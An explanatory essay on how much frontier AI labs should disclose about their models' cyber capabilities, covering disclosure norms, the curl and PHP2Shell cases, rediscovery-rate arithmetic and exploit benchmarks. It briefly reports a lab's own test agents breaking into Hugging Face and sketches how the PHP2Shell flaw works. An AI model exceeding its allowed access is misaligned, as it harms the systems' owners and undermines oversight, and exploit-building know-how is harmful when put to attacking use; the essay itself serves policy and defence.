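# Should frontier AI labs publish more about the cyber-security risks of their models?

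## What can an AI lab disclose about cyber risk, and what do labs disclose now?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their newest models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Defenders want this ability so they can fix flaws before attackers find them, and attackers want it too. The labs test for it during development, so they tend to know before outsiders what a model can do, and sometimes exactly which programs it can break. Security researchers, governments and the labs themselves disagree about how much of this information the labs should publish.

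Researchers and software makers argued about disclosure long before AI was involved, and most of their terms also apply to AI. An example of one small software flaw is enough to introduce them.

### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

curl is a free program that transfers data to and from internet addresses. It runs inside phones, cars, televisions and much else; its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Users can keep their usernames and passwords for various servers in a text file called .netrc, where curl looks them up. From version 8.11.1 on, the lookup had a mistake in it. If someone asked for an address that contained a username but no password, and the file had no entry for that username, curl could take the password of a different user of the same server and use that instead.

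This is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, hardware or a cryptographic method that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to do something the owner did not permit. Here, an exploit would trigger the mix-up on purpose and capture the password. Security people call a vulnerability a zero-day while the maker does not know about it or has not yet fixed it.

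Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research, a company that uses AI tools to look for flaws, reported the problem to the project on 14 May 2026, according to curl's advisory, *CVE-2026-8926* (2026). (The number is the flaw's entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a shared catalogue.) Stefan Eissing wrote the patch, the software change that removes the vulnerability. On 17 June the project alerted the distributors who package curl for Linux systems. On 24 June it published the advisory and released version 8.21.0, which contained the patch. The public learned of the flaw 41 days after the project did. This practice of telling the maker first and the public later, usually after a fix or a deadline, is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The release addressed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in the newsletter *Daniel's week*.

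A patch protects users only once they install it, which can take a long time. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, opened its own entry for the flaw, *Bug 2496760 (CVE-2026-8926)* (2026), on 3 July. The entry still had the status "NEW" at its last edit on 28 September, 96 days after curl's release. That status does not prove that all of Red Hat's customers were still exposed, since linked entries can track the work separately. But attackers could read the advisory throughout those 96 days. The delay mattered little here because curl rated this flaw "Low". With a serious flaw, most of the danger comes between the patch's release and its installation.

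Researchers set disclosure deadlines because some software makers are slow to fix flaws. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, long told makers that it would publish its report after 90 days, or 30 days after a fix if one arrived in time. Ninety days became the usual deadline, but not everyone liked it. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes a 2015 dispute over it between Google and Microsoft.

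### Five kinds of information

A lab may have five kinds of knowledge about cyber risk, including knowledge of software flaws. Each kind is useful to different people.

Capability tests measure how well a model attacks computer systems under controlled conditions. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a harder test in which the model must carry an attack through many steps on a simulated computer network. A power company's security staff can use the results to judge how soon to expect stronger attackers, governments can use them to plan, and outside researchers can try to repeat them. However, it is difficult to determine how well the scores reflect a model's real danger. Attackers also learn from the results which model is worth renting or stealing. A score doesn't teach anyone to break into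 a network, but the prompts, tools and transcripts from the test come much closer to doing so.

The details of a flaw that a model has found become less sensitive with time. Before a patch exists, they are useful to attackers, and the person who most needs them is the maintainer, who looks after an open-source program and writes its fixes, often as a volunteer. Once there is a patch, users need to know whether their version is affected. One of the other flaws fixed in curl's June release was found with Anthropic's Mythos model. It allowed curl to reuse an open connection that had the wrong encryption settings. Andrew Nesbitt reported it on 6 May, "powered by Mythos" according to curl's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026), and the details stayed private until the fix came out on 24 June.

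A lab can also disclose attacks that its customers carry out with its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes three cases from a report that Anthropic issued in August 2025. One criminal used its Claude Code tool to steal data and extort the victims, letting the model choose which data to take and how much ransom to demand. North Koreans used Claude to get remote jobs at American technology firms under false pretences, and a person with little technical skill used it to build ransomware, then offered it for sale. If the lab includes indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a file hash or a server address, security teams can search their systems for the same attackers. Other labs can look for the same customers. But the attackers may also learn how they were detected, and imitators can get ideas from the report.

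Labs can also disclose break-ins by their own agents, which are models that act through software tools with little supervision. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that Astra, a model it had not yet released, "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", a platform for sharing AI models. The models that were involved also belonged to OpenAI. The victim of a break-in needs the details first, to find out what the agents touched. Other labs that run similar tests can check whether their own agents could get out the same way, and customers and regulators can judge how careful the lab was. An attacker could use the same details to find any hole that is still open. The lab also has an unusually strong motive to stay silent about these incidents, because disclosing them exposes its own failure.

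Finally, some weaknesses have no quick fix. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A patch cannot repair the mathematics, so everyone who relies on it has to move to other methods. The two labs had expected their own move to take several years before they brought it forward to the first half of 2027. System owners need a warning so that they can start moving, but a hint about where to look may be enough for a capable attacker to find the weaknesses. The labs told the US government first. In public they confirmed that the weaknesses exist and that the newer "post-quantum" standards do not share them, but they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

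### Publishing, releasing and telling in private

A lab can publish information about a model without releasing it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public but published its system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI published its August notice about Astra before releasing the model. A lab can also sell a model to anyone and disclose very little about it. A reader can therefore consistently want labs to publish their test results in full and tightly control the model.

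Restricted access, the middle course for models, means giving a model or a finding only to vetted people or organisations. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic's programme had three tiers by October 2026: one for defensive work such as malware analysis, one that adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, and one with the fewest restrictions for a small group that tests power grids, flight systems and similar systems. Restriction probably delays the spread of hacking ability by months and not much more. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that in June 2026 the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand predicted that comparable ability would be widely available within the year, whatever the labs did to hold it back.

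Instead of publishing information, a lab can share it privately with recipients it chooses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs one channel for this. Its director, Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that the Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities under a voluntary agreement, and that many labs also have channels to the US government. The law may require some private reporting. Private sharing warns people who can act on a danger without informing attackers, but nobody else can check what the lab said or act on it.

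That limit applied to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to Mythos. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA. They at first worked under confidentiality agreements that they had requested, which Anthropic later loosened. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that regulators had been pressing privately for this change because the programme left out most of the authorities that supervise banks.

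Labs can also disclose only some of the details. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced for Project Zero, Google publishes the name of the affected product, the date of its report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details until later. The trial also covers Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities.

### What the labs publish now

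The most general documents are the safety frameworks, in which a lab sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have published a framework that treats cyber attacks as a key risk. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), most of the thresholds cover models that could either let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or run a whole attack without a human. Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, and Google DeepMind's is the ability to provide "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks. The Forum concedes that nobody has settled how much help counts as "significant", so each lab has considerable discretion in deciding whether it has crossed its own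 threshold.

OpenAI has two upper capability levels, "High" and "Critical", and its use of them is the clearest case so far of a lab warning the public in advance. On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It defined High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits remotely against well-defended systems, or to meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. As evidence, it cited capture-the-flag scores, which had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

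That was a planning assumption, but the headline of Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* put it a little more firmly. The article noted that the company had not said when the first such model would arrive or which kind it would be. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the main cause was the models' growing ability to work for long periods, and added that any defended network would catch the resulting brute-force attacks "pretty easily". Later events supported OpenAI's caution more than Matin's reassurance. By 7 August 2026 OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, and could not rule out Critical for Astra. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from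 a one-line goal. OpenAI published the August notice the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical, and gave very little detail about the tests.

Labs have different rules for disclosing flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI normally publishes only with the maker's consent, but reserves the right to publish without it if, for instance, attackers are already using the flaw or the maker does not respond. Anthropic has used a 90-day deadline. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline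 to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Both teams, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, give the same reason for the change. If one model can find a bug, somebody else's model probably can too, so flaws no longer stay secret for three months.

Anthropic also keeps a running count on a public dashboard, which listed 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). For findings that are still secret, it publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text of the finding. The hash does not reveal the finding, but once the details are published, anyone can check that they match the hash Anthropic published earlier.

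China is harder to place in this scheme because the Forum has no Chinese members, so its comparison of thresholds has no Chinese entry. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN678* (2026) reproduces curl's June advisories, which credit four researchers at Tencent's Xuanwu Lab with reporting that curl could keep a proxy password after a program had tried to clear it. Tencent develops its own general-purpose models, but the credit doesn't include a model name or a test result. The table lists it alongside some of what the American labs made public in 2026.

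| Lab | Example from 2026 | Kind of information | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card for Mythos Preview (April) | Test results | Meserole |
| Anthropic | Dashboard of flaws found by Claude models (November) | Flaws found | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Notice that Astra might be Critical (August) | Test results, in outline | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Joint statement on cryptography (December) | Weakness with no quick fix | OpenAI and Anthropic |
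| Google | Report on an exposed server that held an attacker's exploit-building tool (November) | Attackers' methods | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Tencent | Flaw reported to curl (advisory in June) | A flaw, with no model named | CERT-Renater |

### What counts as community engagement

People who favour fuller publication often say that it lets "the community" engage with the labs' work. Here, community engagement means outside researchers testing, replicating, criticising and building on that work, and maintainers and defenders acting on it, but it excludes headlines and page views.

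curl's dealings with Mythos show both halves. In May 2026 Stenberg received a report from someone who had run the model on curl's code. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work curl's security team agreed with one of them, judged three to be false alarms and classed the last as an ordinary bug. The team then prepared a fix, which is the acting part, and Stenberg published the tally on daniel.haxx.se with the verdict that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", while allowing that one program is a small sample. Anthropic's dashboard has drawn outside checking of the same sort. In June the security firm VulnCheck went through it and counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's own 90-day deadline without publication.

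Engagement in this sense is much less common than disclosure. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's November count and patched 629, about one in eight of the total. Patches take time and many of the reports were recent, but there are also few people to handle them. By the spring of 2026, curl alone was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of the year before, and Stenberg was spending nearly every working day on them.

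## When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

Attackers and defenders read the same advisories, and which side gains more depends on what each already knew, what it can do with the information, and whether anyone can fix the problem. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) built these considerations into a framework for researchers whose work others might misuse. They wrote it soon after OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news.

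The framework covers only effects on security, not scientific progress or the public's ability to hold labs to account, so a publication that fails the test may still be worthwhile.

### What each side gains

Publication does little harm if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, since they may discover it themselves or learn it from each other. Researchers often also argue that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument because if every group accepted it, every group would publish. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

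Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others help only people who already have money, equipment and skill. Publication therefore most helps attackers who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but too little to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and its position depends on what the researcher publishes. Working exploit code extends it down to people with almost no skill, while a bare insight helps mainly experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Information meant for defence can also help attackers, as when a description of a detection system shows them how to evade it.

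How much publication helps defenders, too, depends on what they already knew and whether they can use the information. It also depends on whether someone finds a remedy, and publication may bring in more people to look for one. There may be no remedy, because the weakness lies in the foundations of the system or because the attack overwhelms any defence. If there is one, it still has to reach everyone affected. The owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once, but a flawed door lock has to be replaced on every door that uses it.

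Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Other people can usually find the same flaw, so secrecy doesn't protect much. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a large building's master key from a single ordinary key. There was no cheap and complete remedy, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but the researcher came from computer security, where people expected such findings to be published. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect against a nuclear attack.

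### Do the habits of software security suit AI?

Shevlane and Dafoe worried that AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking the assumptions behind them. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University master's students who published their own copy of GPT-2, criticised OpenAI for delaying release by several months when software researchers often wait only about one. However, software researchers wait so that the flaw can be patched. When criminals cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive an employee by telephone, they exploited people's habit of trusting a voice they recognise, which nobody can patch. Detection doesn't solve the problem either, since attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

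Much of this argument depends on AI being used to target people's social habits. But cyber attacks mostly target software, which the older norms were made for. So the warning applies more to some of the five kinds of information a lab may hold than to others.

The argument for disclosing software flaws applies best to flaws that a model finds in other people's programs. A mistake in curl is the same whether a person or a model finds it, and the same maintainers can fix it. The argument also applies fairly well to break-ins by a lab's own agents, as long as the lab and the victim close the hole before they describe it. They control the affected systems, so they don't have to wait for millions of users to act.

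Publishing a model's test results doesn't lead to a fix the way disclosing a software flaw can, since nobody can patch a model's ability to break into networks. The argument for publishing scores is instead that they give attackers little they can use and may prompt defenders to install patches faster.

Misuse reports can help attackers evade detection. A server address helps defenders only until the attacker moves to another server, so the lab should share it quickly. The lab's method of spotting customers who misuse its models may stay useful for longer if it stays private. Shevlane and Dafoe give a parallel from Grover, a model built to generate fake news so that others could learn to detect it. After its makers filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

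The warning applies most strongly to weaknesses in cryptography, which resemble those in the master-key locks. But these weaknesses may not stay secret either, since two labs found some independently.

### The dispute over full disclosure

The software norm of coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise that came out of a long argument. Supporters of full disclosure wanted researchers to publish every detail of a flaw at once, with or without a patch, because software makers tended to ignore private reports and users couldn't protect themselves from a danger they didn't know about. Opponents answered that this gave attacks to people who could never have devised them.

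*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models how long a software maker should have to patch a flaw before it is disclosed publicly. A planner sets this protected period to minimise the total harm to society, and the maker then decides when to release its patch. Because the maker bears only part of the harm that attacks cause, it tends to patch later than would be best for society. The planner can get it to patch sooner by shortening the period.

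*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) estimated that disclosure made software vendors 137% more likely to patch a vulnerability, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The study combined records from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates disclosure, and the security site SecurityFocus.

A later analysis of the team's data, which covers 2001 to 2003, gives less reason for confidence. In the raw figures, makers patched publicly disclosed flaws more slowly than private ones, perhaps because researchers kept the most dangerous flaws private and makers fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) concluded that private reporting delayed patches by about 35% on average, but by only about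 13% for severe flaws. That conclusion is doubtful because the post used a Cox model, which estimates how quickly an event happens, and a positive coefficient normally means the event comes sooner. If the post describes its variables correctly, its printed results suggest that private reports brought faster patches. The model also fitted the data poorly. Disclosure probably does put pressure on slow makers, but the 29-day figure is a weak basis for policy in 2026.

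The other half of the dispute is about attacks. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, set out to measure how attackers as well as software makers respond. A follow-up by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that flaws with a public patch drew more attacks on average than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. A patch reduced attacks on flaws that were already public. If the flaw had been secret, releasing the patch also disclosed it and set off a spike in attacks, which then faded.

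### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Secrecy is most useful when nobody else is likely to find the flaw. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how likely it is that someone else will find the same flaw, and their results differed quite a lot.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, checked which of the flaws behind just over 200 privately held zero-day exploits had become public. It estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, a paper by Herr, Schneier and Morris from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software such as browsers and Android. It estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year. For Android alone, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days.

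Different samples could explain much of the gap. RAND's exploits came from people who wanted to keep them secret and may have picked obscure flaws, whereas the Harvard data came from programs that many researchers search at once. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody, though such cases do occur. rfxn's *cpanel sessionscribe field notes week 1* (2026) describes a trace on one server that, if its timestamp is genuine, shows an attacker using a flaw in the web-hosting program cPanel about four months before the flaw was disclosed in April 2026.

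An illustrative calculation shows why the rate matters so much. Suppose that publishing a flaw at once brings a patch in 10 days, and that attackers can use the flaw on all 10. Suppose that telling only the maker brings a patch in 60 days, and that attackers meanwhile find the flaw at a constant rate of r per day. The chance that they have it by day t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up this chance over the 60 days gives the expected number of days on which attackers hold an unpatched flaw:

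60 − (1 − e^(−60r))/r

At a rate of 0.1% a day, this comes to about 1.8 days, compared with 10 days of exposure from publishing at once, so withholding is much better. At 3% a day it comes to 32 days, and withholding is much worse. The two policies break even near 0.63% a day, which means a 31% chance that attackers find the flaw within the 60 days. The table converts the 2017 estimates into daily rates and adds a column for a maker that needs only 30 days. Withholding is better where the entry is below 10 days.

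| Rate per day | Equivalent to | Exposure, 60-day patch | Exposure, 30-day patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016% | RAND's 5.7% a year | 0.3 days | 0.1 days |
| 0.06% | Harvard's upper figure, 20% a year | 1.1 days | 0.3 days |
| 0.1% | 31% a year | 1.8 days | 0.4 days |
| 0.25% | Harvard's 13.9% in 60 days for Android | 4.3 days | 1.1 days |
| 0.63% | 31% in 60 days | 10 days | 2.7 days |
| 3% | 83% in 60 days | 32 days | 10 days |

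On these assumptions, withholding is better at every rate that the 2017 studies measured. The case for withholding is stronger if publicity speeds up patches by less than 50 days. A gain of 29 days, the 2006 estimate, raises the break-even rate to about 1.6%. If rediscovery becomes faster, a maker can compensate by patching faster. Cutting the private period from 60 days to 30 raises the break-even rate from 0.63% to about 2.9%, which is a good argument for the shorter deadlines that Anthropic and Google have announced.

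The model omits two factors that favour publication. Attackers need time to turn an advisory into an exploit, and defenders can act before a patch exists by switching off a feature or blocking certain traffic. It also omits factors that weigh against publication. Publication equips every attacker at once, while a lone discoverer may use the flaw sparingly, and a patch written in 10 days may be a bad one. Secrets also leak, so r should cover every way that attackers can learn of a flaw, not only finding it themselves. The largest omission is the time users take to install the patch, because the model covers only the period before its release.

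### PHP2Shell

AI affects several of these inputs, and two flaws in PHP tested all of them in the autumn of 2026. PHP is the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. When a PHP program runs out of memory, the engine jumps straight to its clean-up routine, which treats any half-built data left behind as complete. An attacker who shapes that data with a crafted web request can run commands on the server without a password. The press called the flaws PHP2Shell.

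PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem since 2024. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that a developer noticed it while working through the results of an outside audit, but nobody could find a way to exploit it. Each proposed fix had drawbacks, and the work stalled. On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit with OpenAI's models, and on 11 August it reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported a different route on 24 August.

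Three teams in two weeks is far faster than anything in the 2017 studies. The comparison is imperfect, because Calif was working within an OpenAI programme, so the first two teams were searching the same code at the same time, and one famous case is weak evidence about the average flaw. It matters more that the tools were ordinary. Calif's Ryan Austin used no special models and nothing that other people couldn't get, according to OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década* (2026). Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and said that one researcher had done in a week what would have taken a large team months. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) raised the possibility that the flaws were effectively harmless until AI made them exploitable. That would be an argument against looking for them only if attackers had no such models.

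Calif was almost certainly right not to publish in August. The fix required major changes to the PHP engine and took 71 days from the first report, even with OpenAI's help, so a patch within 10 days was unlikely. Even if publicity had cut the 71 days to 40, withholding would still have been better unless attackers had more than about a 2.8% chance of finding the flaw each day.

The flaws were harder to keep secret than the model assumes. The maintainers planned to release the patch on 22 October, after sharing it with companies that package PHP for their own users. On 17 October, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on one of its honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attacks. Amazon could not tell how the attacker knew about them, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). On 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers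 began to circulate online. One person who posted them was a self-employed consultant who had heard about the flaws third-hand and been told there was no embargo, as Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* recounts.

The maintainers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives a timeline of the hours before it. At about 20:00 on 20 October, Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread. At 03:59 the next morning Fastly, which filters web traffic for its customers, saw the first scanning tool named after the flaw. At 07:41 the security company Chainguard released software containing the fix, more than six hours before the official release. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, complained that attackers could now study the fix while most users could not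 yet install it. Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision. By the official release, more than 100 internet addresses had used tools named after PHP2Shell. Not all such traffic was hostile, since senders labelled about a third of it as defensive in the period up to midday on 22 October.

*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises a procedure OpenAI has since proposed for flaws of this kind. Maintainers and researchers first build and test the fix, partly by having frontier models look for ways around it. They then tell the organisations that need a head start, then governments, then a wider circle of distributors and operators, and publish guidance after the patch is out. Each recipient gets only the information its job requires, and the group reconsiders the date if the flaw leaks or someone exploits it. OpenAI already kept its first reports private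 by default, but this plan covers who should be told next in much more detail.

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If 100 organisations each had a 1% chance of leaking (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. OpenAI is asking maintainers and operators how to balance wider sharing against this risk, and the PHP case suggests that the final, widest stage should last hours rather than days.

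### After the patch

Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. AI has made this much faster. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told AFP in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that a demonstration exploit used to take a month or two to appear, and another month or two to reach criminals' toolkits, but that this now takes hours or days. When WordPress, a program for running websites, patched a critical flaw on 17 July 2026, attacks began roughly 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) recorded the first probe at 23:29 UTC and the first clear attack attempt 13 minutes later.

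PHP2Shell also drew exploitation attempts immediately, but very few worked. Modern systems place a program's code at random positions in memory, which an attacker must get past to take control reliably. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that, by 26 October, the only publicly confirmed successes were on decoys. One research group had logged more than 50,000 attempts. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 takeovers of decoy servers configured to make the attack easy. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

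Some attacks continued during the apparent lull. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), the security firm Dream reported around the end of the month that Chinese attackers had broken into 25 servers in a campaign that began on 23 October. The attackers targeted Palo Alto firewalls running outdated software, some of which allegedly belonged to organisations linked to the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes further attacks, from 30 October, on Check Point security gateways. But by mid-November there had been millions of attempts and only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some of the experts in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* thought people had overestimated the threat. Daniel Card, a security consultant, added that nobody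 can see the whole internet and that older break-ins may yet come to light.

Server owners installed the fix much more slowly than attackers moved. A week after the release, the scanning company Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services on a fixed version and 32.5 million on a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Another 60 million showed no version. Upgrades surged on 22 and 23 October and then fell sharply. Censys's count of vulnerable services is probably too high, because some distributors repair an old version without changing its number. But Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that by 19 November Censys still classed more than half of the exposed servers as unpatched. Many owners had no easy upgrade, because 73% of installations ran versions that PHP no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability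 post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Large companies also tend to test patches at length before trusting them, which made more sense when exploits took months to arrive.

After a patch is out, hiding the existence of a flaw or the list of affected versions mostly hurts the owners who have yet to update, since capable attackers can read the patch. Withholding working exploit code can still protect those owners from less capable attackers. The security firm Trail of Bits built an exploit that its chief executive described as reliable on ordinary servers, and as of 26 October it had not released it. The group that attacked the firewalls did not need it, but many of the people behind the failed attempts probably could not have built their own. Publishing the exploit would have helped them most, with tens of millions of servers still unpatched.

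## Can outsiders judge a model's danger from published test results?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Someone who saw only the 100% would probably be far more alarmed than someone who saw only the 39%. The model may have done better on the older flaws because its training data discussed them, or the newer flaws may have been harder.

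Readers can't do much with a score unless they know how the tester got it.

### Four ways to test a model

Most capture-the-flag puzzles test one skill at a time. In an April 2025 contest held by the training company Hack The Box, AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges. That was about as well as the 403 human teams did, but the humans did far better on the multi-step challenges at the end, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, notes that even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines.

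Exploit-building benchmarks test whether a model can write a working attack on a real flaw it has been given. This is close to what criminals do when a patch comes out, as they did with a PHP flaw. But an attacker may also have to find the flaw, get into the right network and avoid detection, and these benchmarks don't test most of that.

Cyber ranges test whether a model can keep a long attack going through many steps. The Last Ones, a range that AISI built, has 32 steps, from scouting a company network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. These results also depend on the range's designers, who decide how well the network is protected and whether anyone is watching it.

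Uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets. These studies are slow and need many skilled volunteers, but they match the labs' own capability thresholds most closely, because several of those thresholds depend on how much a model helps an attacker. A model working alone fails a cyber range test if it gets stuck on one step, but an experienced criminal could do that step by hand and leave the rest to the model.

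### Two benchmarks, two impressions

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. The models received the patch for each flaw. The benchmark divides an attack into 16 capabilities. A model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain control of some memory inside V8's sandbox (a barrier that limits the damage from corrupted memory), escape the sandbox, and finally run code of its own choosing. A program checks the later steps against secret values that change each time, so a false claim of success doesn't pass.

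The unreleased Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. None of the eight public models did this with any flaw under the standard set-up, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did it with one flaw when the researchers ran the model through OpenAI's own coding tool.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap between those two models. Its benchmark has 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Within two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. On the kernel tasks, GPT-5.5 led 22 to 12. Anyone who had read only the ExploitBench results might have worried about Mythos Preview and ignored GPT-5.5, which was already on sale.

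Much of the difference probably comes from the defences. Lee and Brumley left V8's normal defences on, while the main ExploitGym run had the standard ones off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with defences on, Mythos's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. On the V8 tasks alone, Mythos then led by 17 to 3, which is much closer to the ExploitBench result.

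The scores also depend on what counts as success. The 157 and 120 include only attacks that used the flaw the model had been given. The models often succeeded through a different flaw, and counting those attacks raises the totals to 226 for Mythos and 210 for GPT-5.5. The lower figures are more useful to a software maker who wants to know how dangerous one flaw is, but the higher figures are a better measure of the threat because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

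Short time limits can make models look more alike than they are. When given six hours per task instead of two, Mythos kept finding new exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, made almost no progress after the first half hour.

A model's danger also depends on how much it costs to use, which a result such as "18 of 41 flaws exploited" doesn't show. Lee and Brumley report an average of $204 for each Mythos run. Three runs on each of the 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws. So by May 2026, the computing cost of such an exploit was already well below what Google would pay for it.

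### AISI's hardest range

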